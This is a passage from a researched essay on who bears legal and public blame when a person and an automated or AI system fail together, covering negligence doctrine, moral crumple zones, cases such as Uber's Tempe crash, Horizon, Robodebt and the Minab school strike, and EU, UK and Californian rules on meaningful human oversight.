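A duty of care is easiest to establish against the doctor or the hospital. A doctor owes her patients this duty whether or not she uses software. The duty may be harder to establish against a developer that has never dealt with the patient.

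**Breach** depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses a formula named after Learned Hand, an American judge. A person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. By this formula, a doctor who skips the $10 check in the earlier example is negligent if the AI gets 1 per cent of its drafts wrong. If it gets only 0.1 per cent wrong, she is not, because the check costs more than the harm it prevents. As the system improves, signing without reading may stop being a breach, although one patient in every 1,000 still gets a wrong diagnosis.

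Htin also describes a hospital whose AI detects tumours from patterns that people can't see. A doctor couldn't verify its findings, so a court might decide that she was not negligent. The hospital might still be responsible, because it could have tested the system on old cases with known outcomes. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, notes that it can be hard to identify what a person supervising an algorithm should have done.

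To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. Suppose the doctor never opened the scan, and a competent doctor who did would have found the clot 60 per cent of the time. The patient can then show that a proper check would probably have helped. If the figure were 40 per cent, her claim could fail, even though the doctor was just as careless.

Loss of skill could make negligence harder to prove. One doctor's decline should not help her defence, because courts compare her with a competent colleague. But if most doctors lose the ability to find faint clots, even a competent colleague would probably have missed the clot. Some legal systems, including France's, allow compensation for a lost chance. If the injury cost the patient $100,000 and a proper check had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it, the patient could recover about $40,000.

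**Damage** is mostly unaffected, because the patient is just as badly hurt whoever missed the clot.

### When normal practice changes

What counts as a breach may also change as more hospitals adopt AI. While few doctors use it, one who signs its drafts without reading them departs from normal practice. Once most doctors use it, one who signs a draft after a minute can point out that her colleagues do the same, and one who ignores the system may have to justify herself. English courts have traditionally found that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what she did. Under such a rule, a profession that comes to depend on AI could lower the standard by which courts judge it.

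Courts can resist this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a trend in medical cases away from relying only on expert professional opinion, because such opinion can be unreasonable or reflect the profession's own interests. The standard of care can also rise. Htin proposes a central database of AI failures and argues that once a type of failure appears there often enough, developers could no longer call it unforeseeable. A hospital that learned from such a database that its system misses faint clots would find it hard to defend one-minute reviews.

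### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal liability is usually harder to establish, because for most serious crimes a prosecutor has to prove a mental element, such as intention or recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The doctor did not intend to hurt anyone, and if two hundred good drafts had convinced her that the system was safe, she may not have been aware of a risk at all. Automation bias can therefore weaken a charge of recklessness. Some countries also punish extreme carelessness that causes death, and a doctor who never opened a scan might be guilty of that.

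A prosecutor might have a better case against a manager who had read an audit of missed clots and still demanded forty signatures an hour. But the auditors may know the error rate while the ward manager knows how little time doctors have, and perhaps nobody knows both. Chinen (2016) observes in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* that legal responsibility rests more easily on personal culpability than on guilt by association. He argues that holding people legally responsible for what machines do becomes harder to justify as the machines become more autonomous.

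### A signature without control

If courts are to judge the doctor fairly, they need some way to tell whether she had control. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a test for fault-based liability, comparing Spain and France, in a paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presented in October 2026. She asks whether the operator really could control the process, and whether the operator did so. Control has four conditions:

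- **Access to relevant information:** the doctor can open the scan and the patient's notes.
- **Functional understanding:** she knows roughly how the system works and what it tends to miss.
- **A real possibility of contradiction:** she has enough time and freedom to disagree with it.
- **Effective power to intervene:** she can change the diagnosis or stop it from taking effect.

The examples are ours. The doctor clearly meets the first and last conditions, since she has the scan on her screen and can edit the draft. But if she has a minute per draft and a manager questions every change, she has little real possibility of contradicting the system. The hospital controls her time, so in Silva Urdaneta's terms, she provides the signature while the hospital has effective control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the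 person's control, and that the law should avoid unproductive scapegoating.

Silva Urdaneta argues that a hospital is not automatically liable when the doctor is not. Showing that the doctor lacked control rules out one defendant, but the patient still has to prove fault and causation against another. The court has to identify who controlled the relevant technical and organisational conditions. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, assesses an organisation's duties by asking which precautions were possible and reasonable for it. A hospital that tested its system and staffed its wards in line with good practice may have met those duties.

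The patient can also lose when everyone was careless. Suppose the developer, the hospital and the doctor each neglected a precaution that had an independent 30 per cent chance of preventing her injury. If they had all taken care, she would probably have been fine, because the chance that at least one of the three precautions would have worked is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But she can't show that any one of them probably caused her injury, because each precaution would probably have failed on its own.

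Courts sometimes relax the usual rule on causation in cases with several wrongdoers, and lawmakers can avoid some of these problems with strict liability. Without such changes, a harm caused by many people can leave no one legally liable even when several of them are to blame, and careless people have little to fear from a lawsuit that will probably fail. This legal gap is a better reason for concern than the unpredictable machine Matthias describes, and Königs's reassurance does not address it.

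### Duties that nobody can enforce

All of these claims depend on evidence about what happened. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organisation that has to explain the outcome of an AI-assisted decision often lacks the records to do so. The software provider, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of them.

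Companies often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but may not record which version of the model produced the answer, what instructions and documents it received, or which thresholds and later processing shaped the result. Developers also update or replace their models, so a system that a hospital tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Suppose an update in September made the hospital's system less sensitive to faint clots, and the patient came in that October. If the hospital approved the update without testing it, the patient may have a strong claim. But if nobody recorded which version drafted her report, she may be unable to connect the update to her injury. The hospital can't reliably settle the matter by running her scan through the system again, because the system may now be using a different version. Even a complete record of the software would not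 show whether the doctor looked at the scan, unless the hospital also logged which files the doctor opened and for how long.

Silva Urdaneta's abstract treats such records as evidence, not as a fifth condition of control. A perfect log would not have given the doctor more time with the scan, but a court could have used it to find out that she had only one minute and who had set that limit.

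## Who is held to account in practice when a person and a machine fail together?

The patient with the missed blood clot may struggle to prove a case against anyone, but the public usually decides whom to blame before a court rules. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, here the doctor who signed. Several well-documented failures since 1979 fit that pattern at first, though in many of them the blame later shifted.

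### The moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash and absorbs the force, so that the people inside are less badly hurt. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the operator's expense, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

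Elish developed the idea by studying how newspapers and official reports explained accidents. In 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. But within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed "human error". A presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, though its report also described systemic problems at the plant.

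Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. French investigators listed the plane's feedback to the pilots and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

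Aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot. In the United States, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover still goes wrong, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's.

Elish does not deny that the operators made serious mistakes. She also says she is studying perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, so her cases do not show whether courts make the same mistake as headline writers.

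### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to monitor the car and brake in an emergency. Video showed her looking down until just before the impact, and police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television programme.

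Uber had much more control over the car than the video suggested. Its software detected something in the road several seconds before the crash but failed to recognise a pedestrian. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber disabled that feature whenever its software was driving. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake instead, and had not designed the system to alert her when she needed to.

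Within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

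Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because police found that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. But Uber had left her alone in the car to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do well for more than about half an hour. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers as a contributing factor, but only Vasquez was convicted.

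### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury in Miami reached a different result in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for his dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

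McGee told the jury that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake. Tesla replied that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. They relied partly on crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, but that an expert they hired recovered from the car.

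In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages to punish Tesla for its own conduct. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of Tesla's $243 million total.

The judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Calculated on Tesla's share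 of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The two drivers behaved similarly, and the outcomes differed largely because one case was criminal and the other civil. A prosecutor must decide whether a particular defendant committed a crime, while a civil jury can divide fault, and injured people have a reason to pursue the defendant with the most money. The plaintiffs still waited more than six years for a verdict. Lawmakers in some places have tried to avoid such disputes with statutes that move liability away from drivers.

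### Governments that trusted their software

In 1999 the British Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and their contracts made them responsible for many shortfalls in the accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. But the software had bugs that could create false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Sub-postmasters could not see either problem from their branches.

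A change in the law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Prosecutors in England once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after law reformers criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided such evidence, so sub-postmasters had to challenge the system without access to the information that showed its faults.

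A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. Courts began to quash the convictions in 2020, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The presumption about computers was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming it.

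From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation to look for people who had earned too much to qualify for the welfare payments they had received. A computer took each person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and the government would demand some of her benefits back. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

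The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and referred several people for further investigation. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate them, then reversed its decision in 2025.

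In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay far more than they owed. It read the law as requiring parents to return a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. It also used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and the model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax authority.

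The Dutch risk model learned from past cases, but the repayment rule that ruined many families came from an interpretation of the law. Horizon was conventional accounting software, and Robodebt's central error was a division sum that anyone could have checked by hand. Institutions were blaming the wrong people for a computer's output well before they adopted modern AI. Matthias traced the responsibility gap to machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, but in these cases the people in charge could have found the faults and did not look hard enough.

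### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible.

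US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Staff can plan a strike in this single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven can also suggest targets. It uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

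The best-established cause of the strike is outdated information. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that new walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

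Accounts conflict on Maven's part in the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It did not do so for Minab, and missing the problem for that reason would be an omission error.

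The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account, from CNN's sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings came from a different system, or if they covered old data in general rather than this site's. But the accounts point to different failures. If staff relied on the absence of a warning, they trusted the machine too much, whereas officials who dismissed its warnings either trusted it too little or were in too much of a hurry.

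Both accounts place fault beyond whoever approved the strike. Erfan reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would help prevent such harm, so they do not get them.

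Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new features to re-check intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that Maven could have done more to catch the error, though it does not prove that the old version was defective. US courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage repairs.

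Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he does not know whether or how the military used Claude to select targets, and that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of shifting blame to an unnamed "human". His description may well be correct, but it could also be the start of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A person who had minutes to approve a target would have had little chance of discovering information that had been missing from the database for years. International rules on human control of weapons could matter, but they would do little for the victims if nobody knows what that person saw.

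The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official later attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian station KEYT. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The elections were on November 3, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26.

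### Where the blame went

| Case | Who took the blame first | Who had answered for it later | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Safety driver | Safety driver, by a guilty plea | 5 years |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Driver | Driver (67%) and Tesla (33%), pending appeal | 6 years |
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters | Post Office and the state, through compensation | About 20 years to the first quashed convictions |
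| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | The state, through refunds | 4 years to the concession in court |
| Dutch benefits | Parents | Tax authority and cabinet | More than 10 years |
| Minab | Iran, then old intelligence and AI | No one in public | Unresolved after 9 months |

In most of these cases, blame first fell on a person with little power and reached an organisation only after years of work by claimants, journalists or public inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, before a proper investigation. If she is right, the person nearest the accident is most at risk of blame when no proper investigation follows.

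Blaming an organisation does not always make anyone inside it answerable. Taxpayers fund the compensation for Horizon and Robodebt, and many of the officials responsible had left their posts before the inquiries reported. The money and the official acknowledgement that they had been wronged matter a great deal to the victims. But an official deciding whether to approve a similar scheme could conclude from these cases that the personal risk is small.

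### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These cases became famous because someone uncovered what had happened. Until the sub-postmasters won in court, they looked like ordinary thieves. If they had lost, Horizon would not appear on anyone's list of moral crumple zones. Other sub-postmasters, nurses or clerks may have taken the blame for faulty software without being able to prove it. A company that quickly accepts fault and settles may also attract little attention.

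Exposed cases can give a misleading picture of who takes the blame. Suppose operators unfairly take the blame in 100 cases, and companies rightly take it in 10. If outsiders expose only 5 of the operator cases but all 10 of the company cases, companies will seem to take the blame twice as often as operators, when they actually take it a tenth as often. The bias could also run the other way, because writers look for cases that illustrate the idea that operators are unfairly blamed. A fair test would need a full list of failures of one kind, with an independent judgement of who had control in each.

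Experiments avoid some of this problem because researchers can decide who made which mistake. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more. This supports Elish, although people reading short descriptions have less information than a jury.

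Several cases count against a general rule that the nearest person takes the blame. Elish herself discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. The technicians were the people nearest the machine, yet newspapers blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except their patients' pain.

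Blame also goes to the company when there is no operator. In 2023 a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks. In the two benefits scandals, the first to suffer were the people the systems targeted, who had never operated them, and the public showed little anger at front-line staff. Minab partly reverses Elish's pattern. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* notes that AI can become the focus when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it.

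Not every operator who takes the blame is a moral crumple zone. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases that the lawyers could have checked in minutes. Those lawyers had the control that Elish's operators lacked.

The cases therefore support a narrower version of her thesis. The nearest person is most likely to absorb the blame if they were visibly present, seemed able to intervene, and cannot get the evidence that would show how little control they had. The doctor who signed the pneumonia draft fits this description. Her hospital may also be in a weak position against the developer. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and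 are less able to prevent the harm.

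## What does the law require for human oversight to be meaningful?

The doctor who signed the pneumonia draft is easy to blame because her signature suggests more control than she had. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by requiring meaningful human oversight, in which the overseer has the knowledge, time, authority and means to change or stop the outcome. Some rules give people extra rights when no person is meaningfully involved in a decision about them. Others require organisations to arrange effective oversight of an AI system, even if a person already approves everything it produces.

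### Gates and switches

These rules require people in different positions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the positions by what happens if the person does nothing. A human in the loop is a "gate" because no decision is made without her contribution, as when a computer proposes a plan and waits for her approval. A human on the loop is a "switch" because the decision takes effect by default but she can prevent or change it, as when the computer gives her ten seconds to object before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux consider the shift from gate to switch a change in kind, whereas on older scales of automation it is one more small step towards machine authority.

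Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so the doctor is a gate even if she signs without reading. A hospital could also appoint a switch, such as a senior radiologist who monitors the whole arrangement. As a human on the loop, she could correct individual diagnoses and also change the AI system, the reviewer's screen or the organisation around the reviewer, for example by halving the number of drafts that each doctor has to sign. If she watches drafts as they go out, she can still help the patient concerned, whereas auditing last week's drafts can only help later patients. She could also act in advance, for example by barring the system from drafting diagnoses for chest pain.

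People in the same position can also differ in how independent their judgement is. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, an AI system flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram, and a radiologist reviews the image and the patient's history herself. In another, a surgeon sees the organs beneath the skin through an augmented-reality display, so the surgeon's judgement depends on what the display shows. The radiologist can check the AI independently, but the surgeon mostly cannot. A doctor who reads the AI's draft before looking at the scan may be more like the surgeon.

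Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring a person to review a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires a person who is able to intervene in the system when needed.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

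Organisations could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about a loan. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

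In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU rejected that defence. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise, the applicant could not get the explanation she is entitled to under the GDPR, because the credit agency would not have made a decision to explain and the bank generally would not have the information.

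After this judgment, a human signature is not enough to show that a person made the decision. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, so a score that lenders often disregard might not count as a decision. The CJEU also set no threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the system would be a poor threshold, since even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate system. A court would have to examine how the reviewer worked as well as how often she agreed.

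The SCHUFA reasoning might apply to the hospital. A diagnosis that sends a patient home with a blood clot affects her significantly, and a doctor who signs within a minute draws strongly on the draft. But the CJEU was concerned about the gap that arises when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. If the hospital runs the system itself, a court might ask only whether the doctor's review was meaningful. If it was not, the hospital would also have to meet stricter conditions for using health data, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent.

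### What an explanation must contain

The right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can understand the explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell the customer, and summarised the ruling in *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

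The company must explain which personal data it used and how, in a way that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. It cannot just hand over the algorithm. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. For example, the company could tell the patient that the system would have suggested a clot if her notes had mentioned a recent long flight. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

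Such an explanation would do much to make the hospital answerable. But these rules apply to automated decisions, so the hospital may not have to provide one if it successfully argues that its doctor made the diagnosis.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR to let organisations automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. The change has not passed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of data rules on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next. On November 17, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as plans.

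### The British rules on automated decisions

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22, let organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

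Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says that for human oversight to be meaningful, reviewers must take an active part rather than just applying the system's recommendations routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh it up and consider the available input data and other relevant factors. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* notes that the new law also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

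The safeguards, which have applied since February 5, 2026, give people several rights. The organisation must tell them about the decision, let them put their side of the case and challenge the result, and have a person step in if they ask. But Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these particular rights do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even when AI materially influenced the result.

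That is reasonable if the review was meaningful, because the person has already had the human attention that the safeguards are meant to secure. But the organisation is usually the first to judge whether its own reviews are meaningful, and it owes people less if it decides that they are. People who never learn how long the reviewer spent on their case lack the information to challenge that judgment.

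### The duty to find out

British officials also have an older duty that still applies when a person makes the decision. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to abandon a plan to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan.

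The minister lost in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that officials who rely on AI must inquire into the system as well as the individual case. They need grounds for thinking the system is suitable and reliable, and the more they rely on it, the stronger those grounds must be. The Australian officials who ran Robodebt would have struggled to meet such a duty, since the scheme used a person's average income over a year, which is weak evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight.

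But the duty is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that the authority itself decides how far to inquire, and that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because no reasonable authority would rely heavily on a system without knowing something about its reliability. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of the key inputs.

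Officials must also personally make the decisions that the law assigns to them. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) cites a 1992 case in which a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Sales suggests that an official may lawfully use AI if she can show that her oversight was meaningful, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data. This test is almost the same as the one in the EU guidelines. He also proposes that courts examine whether she considered the system's accuracy in live use, the relevance of its inputs, and any important factors that it left out.

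It may be hard to show that an official failed this test. Courts that review government decisions mostly work from written evidence and do not usually order the authority to disclose documents. Sales expects AI cases to need more expert evidence, which will be slow and expensive. The patient would normally sue for negligence instead, because she wants compensation for an injury, not a new decision.

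### California's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written a more exact test of human involvement. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or healthcare, must tell people in advance and explain the decision on request. In many cases they must also let people opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business avoids them if the person who decides does three things:

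- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide, but the agency dropped this in 2025. The final rules therefore do not cover a lender that relies heavily on a score if an employee also properly analyses the rest of the application. The rules exempt much of the medical information that other privacy laws protect, so they would probably not help the patient. They could help a job applicant who suspects that the recruiter looked only at a score.

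The European, British and Californian rules on automated decisions all reward organisations for involving a person. This gives organisations another reason to employ someone just to sign off on decisions, which the tests of meaningful involvement have to prevent.

### Five abilities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers no such reward. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines say that human involvement does not remove this status. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the status depends on what a system is for and where people use it, which adding a reviewer does not change. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The hospital's software would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

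Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), the people assigned to oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. The doctor would need to know that it tends to miss faint clots.
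2. Remain aware of automation bias. She would need to know that she may accept a plausible draft too easily.
3. Interpret the output correctly. If the draft gives pneumonia a probability of 80 per cent, she would need to know whether a clot is part of the other 20.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She would need to be free to write her own diagnosis.
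5. Intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt. Someone at the hospital would need to be able to suspend it if an update made it worse.

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this example the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article specifies how long a review should take. A regulator who objected to one-minute reviews would have to argue that they are not effective oversight, or that a doctor with forty drafts an hour lacks the necessary support.

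These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on July 24, 2026. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission can also exempt products from some of these duties if the safety laws for those products contain equivalent ones.

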